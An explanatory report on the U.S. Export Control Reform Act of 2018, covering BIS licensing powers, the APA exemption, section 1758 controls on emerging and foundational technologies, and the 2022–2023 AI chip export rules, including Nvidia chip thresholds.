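# The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its mandate to control emerging technologies

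## What the Act changed and what powers it gives

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA, or the Act) is the United States statute under which the Commerce Department controls exports of civilian goods, software and technology. Many of these are "dual-use" items, which have military, law-enforcement or weapons applications as well as civilian ones. Congress passed the Act inside a larger defense bill, the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019, which President Donald Trump signed on August 13, 2018. The Act gave the executive branch a permanent, general power to control exports. Section 1758 separately ordered the government to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies", though the government can impose controls under the general power alone.

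The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency in the Department of Commerce, writes and enforces the controls. Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and exporters deal with them far more often than with the statute that authorizes them.

### How an export control works

An export control is usually a license requirement and occasionally a flat ban. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item, the destination country, the recipient and what the recipient will do with it. "Item" covers physical goods, software and technology, and technology includes know-how. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of the items it considers sensitive. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a description and a reason for control.

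Suppose an American company wants to send a foreign repair shop its know-how for the "hot section" of a jet engine, the parts that run hottest. The company first classifies the technology under ECCN 9E003, where the 9 stands for aerospace and propulsion and the E for technology, and then checks the destination. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), the EAR require a license for hot section technology to every country except Canada. The company would therefore have to apply for a license if the shop were in Brazil.

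BIS has nine days from registering the application to grant it, announce a denial, return it, ask for more information or refer it to other departments. State, Defense and Energy may all review it. Each has 30 days to make a recommendation, and a department that doesn't respond in time is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee, whose chair normally decides. For hot section technology, as for emerging and foundational technology, the Act lets the committee decide by majority vote instead. A department that disagrees with the result can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a cabinet-level board and finally to the President. The stages below the President must finish within 90 days, not counting time spent on some steps, such as a request for more information. If BIS refuses the license, it must give its legal basis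 and tell the company what changes might lead to a different decision. The company can appeal within the agency, for instance by showing that the Brazilian shop could easily buy something comparable from a non-American supplier.

If the company's engineers explain the same know-how to a Brazilian colleague in Ohio, they make a "deemed export", because BIS treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country. The U.S. Code's *§ 4801. Definitions* excludes citizens, permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees, from the definition of "foreign person".

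The United States also keeps jurisdiction over an item after it goes abroad. If the Brazilian shop passes the technology to a firm in Turkey, the transfer is a "reexport"; if the recipient is another Brazilian firm, it is an "in-country transfer". Either can require its own license. Reexporting a foreign-made product can also require a license, usually when controlled American content makes up more than 25 percent of it.

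An item that is not on the control list may still need an export license. Nearly everything of American origin is "subject to the EAR", and BIS can require a license because of the buyer or the use. Its best-known tool for this is the Entity List, a public list of foreign companies and organizations that generally may not receive American exports without a license. A less public tool is the "is-informed letter", a notice to a single company that it now needs a license for a stated item or transaction. BIS can send one without first changing the published rules.

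These controls apply to most American exports but block few of them. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 97 percent of exports by value fell under the EAR in 2019, 13.7 percent were on the control list, and 0.4 percent, worth $6.3 billion, needed a license. BIS reviewed 32,993 applications for tangible items that year. It approved about 85 percent, denied just over 1 percent, and returned most of the others without action. The denial rate probably understates the effect of the rules, since exporters who expect a refusal tend not to apply.

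### Why Congress wrote a permanent statute

Modern American export controls date from 1940, and Congress extended them into peacetime with the Export Control Act of 1949. Congress kept setting expiry dates for this authority, and from the 1970s it repeatedly let them pass without renewing it. When the authority lapsed in 1976, President Gerald Ford kept the controls in place under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. A year later Congress passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate foreign commerce after declaring a national emergency, and later presidents used IEEPA during lapses instead.

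The Export Administration Act of 1979, from which today's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) descend, lapsed repeatedly. Presidents used emergency powers to continue the regulations in 1983, March 1984 and September 1990, and again on June 30 and August 19, 1994. Congress revived the Act in November 2000, in a bill whose stated purpose was to increase penalties, but it expired for the last time in August 2001, about ten months later. President George W. Bush's Executive Order 13222 of August 17, 2001, the most recent continuation order listed in the U.S. Code (2014), then kept the regulations in force until 2018. Apart from those ten months, routine export licensing had depended on declared emergencies since 1994. Lawyers had argued since the lapses of the 1980s about how far the regulations remained valid on that basis.

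The most important change in 2018 was to the legal foundation of export controls. The Act returned them to a permanent statutory basis after nearly 20 years of executive orders, the point that Hogan Lovells' client alert *Export control reform 2.0* (2018) led with. Exporters would have noticed little at first. The Act "codifies long-standing BIS policies" and required no changes to the EAR, according to *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), a client alert the law firm Akin Gump published a month after the signing. Existing regulations stayed in force, and pending license applications carried on.

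The Act made other additions besides section 1758. It has no expiry date, and it increased BIS's law-enforcement powers. According to the Congressional Research Service, it is also the first export control statute to treat economic security explicitly as part of national security.

### The general powers

The Act's opening statement of policy, section 4811 of the U.S. Code, taken alone, suggests a cautious regime. The United States is to use export controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only to the extent necessary. Congress declared that controls are most effective when other countries share them. It considered unilateral controls on items widely available from foreign suppliers generally less effective, and said the government should limit them to protecting specific American interests. Congress also listed broad purposes for export controls: stopping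 weapons proliferation and terrorism, preserving American military superiority, strengthening the defense industry, and carrying out foreign policy, including the protection of human rights. The government may use its authority only to further *all* the objectives in the statement, which would be a demanding condition if anyone could enforce it.

The U.S. Code's *§ 4812. Authority of the President* makes the President responsible for controlling items under American jurisdiction whenever anyone exports them, reexports them or transfers them within a foreign country. It also requires the President to control certain activities of "United States persons" relating to nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, plants for making chemical weapons precursors, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. "United States persons" includes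 citizens anywhere in the world, American companies and anyone physically in the country. In 2018, the category of foreign services covered only "foreign military intelligence services", but Congress widened it in December 2022.

The Act authorizes controls on the activities of Americans as well as on items, so an American engineer living abroad needs a license to help maintain a foreign missile even if no American part or document is involved. BIS must deny the license if the work would make a material contribution to the missile.

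Section 4813 of the U.S. Code lists the Secretary of Commerce's duties in carrying out the President's authority, in consultation with State, Defense, Energy and other agencies. The Secretary keeps the list of controlled items and a list of threatening foreign persons and end uses, requires licenses, suspends or revokes them, and can detain or seize shipments. Paragraph (15) provides for telling people "individually by specific notice" that they need a license, which is the statutory basis for is-informed letters. Paragraph (16) lets the Secretary take any other action necessary to carry out the Act, unless other law prohibits it. However, the Secretary generally cannot use the Act to block things that IEEPA bars the President from regulating, such as informational materials.

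The U.S. Code's *§ 4814. Administration of export controls* has the President rely on the same departments and the Director of National Intelligence. Section 4815 covers licensing. Applicants pay no fee and are entitled to know the status of an application and the reason for a denial. Congress suggested 30 days as the normal time for a decision but did not make that binding. BIS must turn down any export that would significantly harm the American defense industrial base.

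Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*, a person who willfully breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Civil fines run up to $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and BIS can also take away the right to export. A violator can be civilly liable without knowing anything was wrong. The D.C. Circuit (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington, sided with Commerce when FedEx contested its power to hold the company strictly liable for aiding and abetting other people's violations.

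### The exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act

Most federal agencies work under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). Before issuing a rule, an agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments and answers the significant ones. Anyone the rule harms can then ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary or contrary to law. The U.S. Code's *§ 4821. Administrative procedure* exempts functions exercised under the main part of the Export Control Reform Act from the APA's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review, with narrow exceptions. BIS can therefore publish a rule that takes effect the same day. It often invites comments anyway, although the Act's general powers don't require it to, as section 1758 does.

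The 1979 law had the same exemption, but Congress softened it with a statement of intent, preserved in the U.S. Code's *§2412. Administrative procedure and judicial review* (2000), that BIS should publish its rules in draft for public comment wherever practicable. The corresponding section of ECRA has no such statement. It requires advance notice to two congressional committees of any proposed amendment to the EAR, with an explanation of the reasons, but gives exporters no general right to such notice.

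A company can still challenge BIS in a few ways. BIS must give the company notice and the chance of a formal hearing on the record before imposing a civil penalty. The company can also bring a constitutional claim, usually that the government denied it due process, or argue that the agency acted *ultra vires*, beyond the powers Congress gave it.

A lawsuit by Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, showed how little that last route offers. In July 2020 Commerce added Changji and ten other Chinese companies to the Entity List, having concluded that Changji used forced labor. Changji denied this and sued. Its lawyers had a respectable argument from the text. The Act requires the Secretary to list foreign persons who are a threat under one paragraph of the policy statement, which covers weapons, terrorism, hostile military programs and critical infrastructure, but human rights appear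 only in a different paragraph.

The D.C. Circuit ruled against the company at the preliminary stage, finding it unlikely to succeed. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd., et al. v. Gina Raimondo*, Judge Katsas (2022) reasoned that the catch-all in paragraph (16) was broad enough to cover human rights listings and that nothing in the Act clearly forbade them. To win an *ultra vires* suit, which Katsas, repeating an earlier judge, called "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a challenger has to show that the agency broke a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". An ordinary misreading of the statute is not enough. The court deferred further to the agency because the case concerned foreign affairs and national security, and it doubted that BIS's failure to follow its own regulations could ever support an *ultra vires* claim.

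In the same opinion, Katsas called the test harder on challengers than *Chevron*, the doctrine under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court abandoned *Chevron* in 2024, which helped companies suing most other agencies, but it is not clear that it helped those suing BIS. The *Changji* test also makes the cautions in the policy statement nearly unenforceable in court, since phrases like "full consideration" and "should be limited" are far from a clear prohibition.

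The argument for the exemption is mainly about speed and secrecy. A foreign buyer can learn from a proposed rule what to stockpile and roughly how long it has to do so. The reasons for listing a company may come from intelligence that the government cannot publish without losing the source. Congress did not state these reasons in the exemption, but the policy statement calls for a system with the flexibility to meet new threats and the ability to "swiftly interdict" unapproved transfers. Months of public comment would fit badly with those aims.

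The speed argument seems strong for new rules, but it does much less to explain why nobody should be able to contest a listing once the surprise is over. Secrecy does not fully explain it either, because judges can read classified evidence in private. When the Pentagon put Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, on a separate list of alleged Chinese military companies, the APA did apply, and in 2021 a federal judge blocked the designation after examining the Pentagon's reasons. *Contrary to National Security*, an article in the Columbia Journal of Transnational Law, points out that companies on the Entity List cannot bring that kind of challenge. Their due process and *ultra vires* claims have mostly had little success.

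Complaints of this sort are older than the Act. Cordell had already asked, in *Judicial Review under the Export Administration Act of 1979*, whether it was time to let exporters challenge decisions in court. The executive branch has been moving in the opposite direction. In March 2025 the State Department declared that all agency efforts to control international trade are a "foreign affairs function", which the APA partly exempts from its requirements. Trade lawyers quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) expected the courts to make the final decision on that. The declaration changes little for controls under ECRA, since Congress had already exempted them.

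In a law review comment on the Entity List, Moloney (2025) describes opaque listings, long delays and limited judicial review. Moloney proposes that the agencies give listed companies a factual justification, cite the provision of the Act behind each listing, hire more staff, and publish a realistic timetable for getting off the list.

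## The order to control emerging technologies, and what came of it

Section 1758 came out of a disagreement over foreign investment. In 2018 Congress was also rewriting the law behind the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury that screens foreign acquisitions of American businesses for security risks. As first introduced, the new law, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), would have let CFIUS review outbound deals as well, such as an overseas joint venture to which an American company contributes intellectual property and technical help. The bill's sponsors worried that such ventures could release important technologies that export controls did not yet cover.

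According to Akin Gump's alert, Congress dropped the idea because CFIUS would have had to review many harmless ventures, while a company could still have transferred the same know-how abroad through an ordinary sale without review. Congress instead ordered the export control agencies to identify the technologies that mattered and control them in every kind of deal. In the Act's policy statement, which is part of the U.S. Code, Congress called for regulating their release "regardless of the nature of the underlying transaction".

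Listing a technology under section 1758 also affects foreign investment in the United States. FIRRMA introduced the first mandatory CFIUS filings. According to *Commerce Department Plan to Nix “Emerging” and “Foundational” Technologies Distinction*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the parties to certain foreign investments must file if the American business makes, designs or tests "critical technologies" that it would need a license or similar authorization to export to the investor. Every section 1758 technology counts as critical. So do most of the sensitive items already on the control list, so a section 1758 listing matters most for technology that BIS had left off the list or controlled only lightly. For example, if BIS listed a startup's software and required a license to send it to China, a Chinese fund that wanted a minority stake with access to the software would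 probably have to notify CFIUS before investing.

### What section 1758 requires

Section 1758, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, requires the President to establish and lead a "regular, ongoing interagency process" with the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. The agencies look for emerging and foundational technologies that are "essential to the national security" and do not already count as critical technologies under other controls. They must use public and classified information, what CFIUS learns from its cases, and the advice of BIS's outside experts. One expert committee has the task of identifying technologies that may develop over the next five or ten years.

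The agencies must consider three factors: the technology's development in foreign countries, controls' possible effect on its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread abroad. An unfavorable finding on one factor makes a unilateral control, one that only the United States imposes, harder to justify but does not rule it out. The process must also include public notice and comment.

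Once the agencies have identified a technology, Commerce "shall establish appropriate controls" on it. Commerce decides how strict the controls are after considering the likely users and uses. At a minimum, it must require a license for exports to countries under an American embargo, including an arms embargo. This minimum therefore applies to China as well as Iran and Russia. Commerce does not have to require licenses for some ordinary business, such as selling a finished product that a company generally offers its customers.

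The controls can be interim ones, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", which means BIS can impose them by sending an is-informed letter. Akin Gump thought in 2018 that this wording gave BIS much of what FIRRMA's sponsors had wanted for CFIUS, since BIS could now stop a single transfer to a single joint venture. The text is less clear about whether the public must be able to comment first. It allows interim controls on technology that the agencies have identified through the interagency process, and that process includes a comment period, which suggests that comments come first. But an interim control that had to wait for comments would be of little use in an emergency. The clause attracted little attention until June 2026, when Commerce used it against two AI models.

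The State Department must then propose each technology to the relevant multilateral export control regime, a group of supplier countries that agree on common control lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, and the Australia Group covers chemical and biological weapons. If a regime has not added the technology within three years of the proposal, the responsible American agency may decide whether national security still warrants a unilateral control. Commerce reports on this process to CFIUS and Congress at least every 180 days, but the section sets no deadline for identifying technologies.

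Most of this was existing practice. In 2012 BIS created a temporary class on the control list, the 0Y521 series, for items not listed elsewhere that give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. BIS described them as typically emerging technologies and allowed itself three years to persuade other countries to adopt the same control. As Akin Gump pointed out, BIS already had the authority, and Congress added a duty to use it and standards for its use.

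The Act doesn't define "emerging" or "foundational", explain how to tell them apart, or define "national security". In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Wolf (2021) argued that Congress deliberately left "national security" undefined so that each administration could define it as threats changed. Wolf had run export control policy at Commerce from 2010 to 2017 and co-wrote Akin Gump's alert. According to the alert, the wording does set one limit by requiring that a technology be "essential" to national security, which should exclude controls that serve only to protect American industry.

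### The 2018 notice

On November 19, 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public for help with these definitions in its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*. The notice listed 14 "representative" categories in which the agencies would look for technologies to control: biotechnology; artificial intelligence and machine learning; position, navigation and timing; microprocessors; advanced computing; data analytics; quantum information and sensing; logistics; additive manufacturing, such as 3D printing; robotics; brain-computer interfaces; hypersonics; advanced materials; and advanced surveillance.

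For artificial intelligence, BIS gave eleven examples, which together covered most of the field. Five were broad methods: neural networks and deep learning, reinforcement learning, evolutionary and genetic computation, planning, and expert systems. Four were closer to applications: computer vision, natural language processing, speech and audio processing, and the manipulation of audio and video, as in deepfakes. The other two were AI cloud technologies and AI chipsets. BIS illustrated "planning" with scheduling and game playing, and "natural language processing" with machine translation. It also listed chip technologies outside the AI category, with systems-on-chip and stacked memory on chip under microprocessors and memory-centric logic under advanced computing.

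BIS invited comments on seven questions:

1. How should it define emerging technology, so that it can identify such technology in future?
2. What criteria would show that a specific technology within these categories is important to national security?
3. What sources could it use to identify such technologies?
4. Which other general categories deserve review?
5. How far has development of these technologies come in the United States and in other countries?
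6. How would controls on specific emerging technologies affect American technological leadership?
7. Are there other approaches, including ones based on a technology's stage of development or maturity?

The 2018 notice imposed no controls. It was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which comes before an agency drafts a rule, so a company could still export a machine translation program on the same terms as before. BIS also said it did not want to extend its jurisdiction to "fundamental research", which the EAR do not cover.

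Companies, academics and other experts sent in 246 responses, according to *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof, 2021), a staff report for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Some respondents urged BIS to control certain high-end AI chips according to their end use. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a separate body created by Congress, gave the same advice in March 2021. Rafaelof also noted academic support for focusing on chipmaking equipment, because AI chips have broader commercial uses. Both suggestions are much narrower than "neural networks and deep learning", and both cover products that a customs officer could recognize.

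### The controls BIS issued

The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a public tally of its section 1758 controls on its *Emerging Technology Division* page. The first control came in May 2019.

| Date of rule | What BIS controlled | Regime |
|---|---|---|
| May 23, 2019 | Five items, including post-quantum cryptography, some microwave transistors and deep-water acoustic systems | Wassenaar Arrangement |
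| January 6, 2020 | Software for training a neural network to analyze geospatial imagery | None; expired January 2023 |
| June 17, 2020 | 24 precursor chemicals and single-use biological cultivation chambers | Australia Group |
| October 5, 2020 | Six items, including software for advanced chip lithography, wafer-polishing technology and suborbital craft | Wassenaar Arrangement |
| October 5, 2021 | Software for nucleic acid assemblers and synthesizers | Australia Group |
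| August 15, 2022 | Chip-design software, two semiconductor materials and a combustion technology | Wassenaar Arrangement |
| January 17, 2023 | Four marine toxins | Australia Group |
| December 23, 2024 | Automated peptide synthesizers | Australia Group |

BIS's page of emerging-technology controls lists 46 multilateral controls and one unilateral control, though 24 of the 46 come from one rule and each cover a single chemical. BIS updated the page in August 2026 or later, but it lists no rule after December 2024. Several entries concern chipmaking, but none of the multilateral controls covers an AI model or an AI chip.

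The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) imposed a unilateral control on software for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type often used for images, to find objects in geospatial imagery. The rule covered only programs with all four of its listed features, regardless of how well they found objects. A program had to let the user pick out examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house, through a graphical interface; even out differences in the examples' scale, color and rotation; train the network on them; and use the trained network to find the object elsewhere by matching rotational patterns. Exporters needed a license for every destination except Canada.

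BIS did not cite section 1758 in that rule. It used the older 0Y521 series, put the rule into force on the day of publication and took comments afterwards, relying on the Act's exemption from ordinary rulemaking. BIS made the connection later, when it extended the control for a third year and described the software as "an Emerging Technology" in the title of its *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). The United States had meanwhile proposed the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members did not reach consensus. BIS could have looked for a way to keep the control without the other members' agreement, but it let the control expire, and under the rule the software again had no entry on the control list.

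The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not ask the public about foundational technologies until August 2020, two years after the Act. Its *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies* (2020) described them as technologies that may warrant stricter controls if a present or potential application poses a national security threat. That could describe almost anything with a military use. BIS mentioned chipmaking equipment, lasers, sensors and underwater systems as possible examples, but proposed no list. It asked eight questions, including one about controlling end uses and users instead of technologies. By May 2022, it had not identified any foundational technologies, according to Morrison Foerster.

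That month BIS gave up the distinction between emerging and foundational technologies in a proposed rule on four marine toxins (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Control List*, 2022). BIS could have called the toxins foundational because they occur in nature, but new methods had made them easier to synthesize and purify, which made them look more like an emerging technology. Another example it gave of a technology that is hard to classify was one that a company already produces and is improving while its competitors are still developing it. BIS acknowledged that sorting technologies into the two categories had "sometimes delayed the imposition of controls", and said it would call all of them "Section 1758 technologies" from then on. The change did not affect which technologies count as critical for CFIUS.

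The toxins then followed much the process Congress had designed. BIS proposed a unilateral control and asked for comments. It said in a press statement that it expected to take the proposal to the Australia Group in July 2022 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). The multilateral control followed in January 2023, eight months after the proposed rule.

The August 2022 rule was more important for computing. It covered software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current. Chipmakers were adopting this design for their most advanced processors. The rule also covered gallium oxide and diamond substrates, which are used to make semiconductors that can work at high voltages and temperatures. The fourth item was technology for pressure gain combustion, which burns fuel in an engine more efficiently. BIS controlled all four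 for national security reasons, with the agreement of Wassenaar's members.

Peptide synthesizers took longer to control. These machines build chains of amino acids, and researchers use them to make candidate drugs for testing. BIS worried that a weapons program could use them to make toxins. It published an advance notice in September 2022 and received five comments, which it answered in its *Request for Comments* of April 2023. A common objection was that customers would buy the machines from Europe, which had no such control. BIS said it would work with other countries but could act alone if necessary. It proposed to control automated machines that could make chains of more than 75 amino acids and produce 100 milligrams at 75 percent purity in one run. BIS expected about 40 license applications a year, some of them for deemed exports to foreign students and faculty at American universities.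 It issued the final control in December 2024, with the Australia Group's agreement.

### Was BIS too slow?

In a June 2021 report, Rafaelof accused Commerce of having "failed to carry out its responsibilities". BIS had published no complete list of emerging technologies, and the expert committee had first met under its new mandate in May 2020, 21 months after the Act became law. BIS had not proposed a rule on gene-editing software until November 2020, two years after the 2018 notice, and had not yet made it final. Meanwhile, companies could export technologies that BIS might later decide to control.

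Rafaelof was also concerned about CFIUS, which had to screen many deals without a list showing which ones required a filing. American AI startups received just over $17 billion of foreign investment in 2019 and 2020. That figure includes investors from all countries and startups with nothing sensitive to protect, so it doesn't show how much CFIUS should have reviewed. CFIUS could also intervene without a filing. In May 2020 it stopped Ekso Bionics, a California maker of robotic exoskeletons, from forming a joint venture with Chinese investors, although BIS had issued no control on robotics under section 1758.

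That September, BIS replied at a hearing of the same commission. In *Prepared Statement of Jeremy Pelter*, Pelter (2021), the bureau's acting head, said that the agencies had already identified 37 emerging technologies and secured multilateral controls on 36 of them. Pelter also said that BIS did not have to produce a separate list, because new controls go on the existing Commerce Control List. The text of section 1758 supports this reading. Wolf agreed, but suggested that BIS mark the relevant entries so that Congress could see what the bureau had done.

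The figure of 37 probably overstates the effect of section 1758, because some of these controls would likely have appeared without it. The figure includes the 24 chemicals, and Rafaelof observed that the June 2020 controls did not seem to come from the categories in the 2018 notice. They came from the Australia Group's regular work, whereas Congress had asked for efforts "in addition to traditional efforts" to update the regimes' lists.

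Pelter had a better argument about effectiveness. The United States was only one of several leaders in many emerging fields, and China was close behind in some. If BIS restricted American companies alone, foreign competitors could take over the sales, China would still get the technology, and American companies would lose revenue that paid for research. Controls could also make it harder for American researchers to work with colleagues in allied countries. Pelter cited satellites, which the United States began to regulate as munitions in 1999 while other countries treated commercial ones as dual-use goods. The American share of global satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 percent in 1996–1998 to 41 percent in 2002–2005. The fall may have had other causes, and the munitions rules were unusually harsh. They required licenses for every country and applied to foreign products with any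 amount of controlled American content, so a narrower control might do much less damage.

Wolf thought AI was an especially hard case. Engineers can take a missile apart and list the components that matter, but AI is largely know-how that people around the world create and exchange every day, using widely available tools. Wolf argued that nobody could tell whether BIS was moving too slowly or too fast until the government decided what it meant by "national security" in this context. Wolf also warned that announcing plans too early could push companies to move their research abroad, and asked Congress for patience and more money for the agencies. Wolf left it to BIS to explain why it had taken two years even to ask about foundational technologies.

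The same testimony exposes a weakness in BIS's preference for multilateral controls. The regimes exist to stop the spread of weapons. With rare exceptions, they have no mandate to address strategic competition or China's use of ordinary commercial technology for its military, which were among the main reasons Congress had acted. Wassenaar also decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block new controls. Waiting for the regimes would therefore leave out many of the technologies that section 1758 was meant to cover. Wolf proposed that the United States instead form small groups with the allies that produce each technology and persuade them to broaden their own laws, which Wolf expected to take years.

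According to Cotoia, a compliance consultant, the commission recommended in November 2021 that Congress give the job of identifying the most sensitive technologies to a new group in the Executive Office of the President, chaired by the Secretary of Defense. Representative Michael McCaul, then the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected when BIS merged the two categories in 2022 because he feared that foundational technologies would now escape control altogether. McCaul said members of Congress had given up CFIUS review of outbound joint ventures in exchange for section 1758. By 2022 Congress was again considering whether to screen outbound investment.

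The complaint about foundational technologies seems justified, especially since BIS admitted that the categories had caused delay. The case for quickly controlling the broad AI categories in the 2018 notice was much weaker. A license requirement for "computer vision" would have covered much harmless work, and foreign laboratories would have carried on regardless. BIS also had less reason to hurry than its critics assumed, because it could restrict particular buyers and uses under its general powers. Pelter pointed out that in 2020 BIS had tightened its rules on exports to military users in China, and that its Entity List already included about 420 Chinese entities. BIS used its general powers again when it restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022.

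## Which powers the AI chip rules rest on

The rules on AI chips rest on the Act's general powers, although the 2018 notice listed AI chipsets and advanced computing. On October 7, 2022, BIS restricted exports to China of advanced chips, the computers that contain them and some of the equipment for making them. In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) named the Act as its authority and relied on the Act's exemption from ordinary rulemaking, so it published no proposal first. It also invoked the Administrative Procedure Act's exception for military and foreign affairs functions.

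BIS added two computing entries to the control list. ECCN 3A090 covers chips above certain performance limits, and 4A090 covers computers and components that contain such chips. BIS controlled both for "regional stability", a reason it uses for items that could upset the military balance in part of the world. BIS mostly uses the "national security" reason for items that other countries have also agreed to control, such as the chip-design software it controlled in August 2022, but it did not need other countries' agreement for a regional stability control. Exporters now needed a license to send the chips to China, and BIS would normally refuse it. The requirement did not apply to deemed exports, so it did not affect Chinese engineers working for American chip companies in the United States.

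BIS said it had not used section 1758 because that section requires public notice and comment, and the need to respond to China was too urgent to wait for them. It gave this reason in a single sentence, in the part of the rule on chipmaking equipment. The reason probably applies to the chip controls too, since BIS referred to "this rule" as a whole and elsewhere cited "immediate concerns" about China as its reason for those controls.

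The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was partly responsible for the urgency. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the October 2022 chip controls a year later, BIS told commenters that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile supercomputer parts. That is a good argument against a long comment period in October 2022, but it doesn't explain why BIS had proposed no chip control in the four years since it asked the public about AI chipsets. BIS also had a faster tool, the is-informed letter. In August 2022 it had sent one to Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, requiring a license for the company's best data center chips, the A100 and H100. BIS could have kept such letters in force while it took comments, though they would have bound only the companies that received them.

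### How the two routes differ

| | General powers | Section 1758 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | None about the particular technology | The technology is essential to national security; agencies must also consider three factors, including foreign development |
| Public comment | Optional, and often after the rule is in force | Part of the process for identifying a technology |
| Speed | A rule can take effect on the day of publication | 8 months from proposal to final rule for the marine toxins; 27 months from first notice to final rule for peptide synthesizers |
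| Other countries | A stated preference for shared controls, but no duty to seek them | The State Department must propose the control to the relevant regime |
| Effect on CFIUS | Depends on the reason for control | The technology always counts as critical |

The CFIUS difference matters less for chips than the table suggests, because the statute that governs CFIUS counts items on the control list as critical technologies if BIS controls them for regional stability. Foreign investors in a startup that designs chips above the 3A090 limits may therefore have to file with CFIUS, just as they would if BIS had used section 1758.

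By listing the chips for regional stability, BIS also put them outside Section 1758, which covers only technologies that do not already count as critical under other controls.

BIS promised in 2022 to replace its unilateral chip control with a multilateral one if a multilateral regime adopted one. Had the control been issued under section 1758, the State Department would have had to propose a multilateral control. The proposal would have had little chance in the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia can block new controls, but it would have started the three-year period for deciding whether to keep the control unilaterally.

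The difference in speed may also be shrinking. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026), in June 2026 BIS sent the White House an interim final rule on "critical technologies" that the government's regulatory agenda described as based on section 1758. An interim final rule normally takes effect before the agency has addressed comments.

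### Why BIS did not have to finish what it began in 2018

The 2018 notice was a request for information, and in it BIS did not promise to wait until the process ended before controlling the listed technologies. The general powers have no exception for emerging technologies, and section 1758 does not make its own process the only way to control them.

BIS's reliance on its general powers looks legally sound, though a lawyer could object that a specific provision usually prevails over a general one. Congress wrote a procedure for exactly this kind of technology, with public comment, and the procedure means little if BIS can skip it whenever it wants to act quickly. But courts favor the specific provision when the two conflict, and BIS can obey both of these. A challenger would also have to meet the *Changji* test by pointing to a clear and mandatory prohibition, and section 1758 contains none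 against using the general powers.

Because BIS skipped the comment period, it received the 43 relevant comments on the 2022 rule, covering 78 topics, only after the controls were in force. One commenter pointed out that BIS had placed certain computer technology under a national security control as well as the regional stability one, which created license requirements for every country except Canada, including for deemed exports. BIS agreed that this was a mistake and corrected it in the 2023 revision. Another commenter said that BIS had not seemed ready to advise the public on the rule shortly after publication. BIS replied that it had trained staff, held a briefing and published answers to common questions.

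### Two Nvidia chips under the 2022 limits

A chip fell under ECCN 3A090 in 2022 only if it met two thresholds. It had to exchange data with chips other than ordinary working memory at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Its processing speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it was processing, also had to reach 4,800. Multiplying by bit length puts a chip that does many simple calculations on the same scale as one that does fewer, more precise ones.

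According to Nvidia's published specifications, the A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 312 × 16 = 4,992. The result is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip does twice as many operations per second on them. Its link to other chips ran at 600 gigabytes per second, so it reached both limits and needed a license.

Within weeks Nvidia was selling the A800 in China. It had the same processing speed, and therefore the same score of 4,992, but Nvidia had cut the link to 400 gigabytes per second. Adding the chip's ordinary connection to its host computer, at 64 gigabytes per second, brings the total to only 464, so the A800 fell outside 3A090. Slower links hinder the training of a large model because the work is spread over many chips that must keep exchanging results.

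In October 2023 BIS dropped the transfer-rate test. BIS said in one reply to commenters that it had kept this parameter, but the revised entry has no such limit. BIS also renamed the processing score "total processing performance" (TPP) and clarified how to calculate it. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough on its own to bring a chip under the controls, so they now covered the A800. To stop companies from selling smaller chips in larger numbers instead, BIS introduced "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. A less powerful chip could now need a license if its performance density was high enough.

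| Chip | Processing score | Link, GB per second | License for China, 2022 limits | License for China, 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 900 | No | No |
| H200 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

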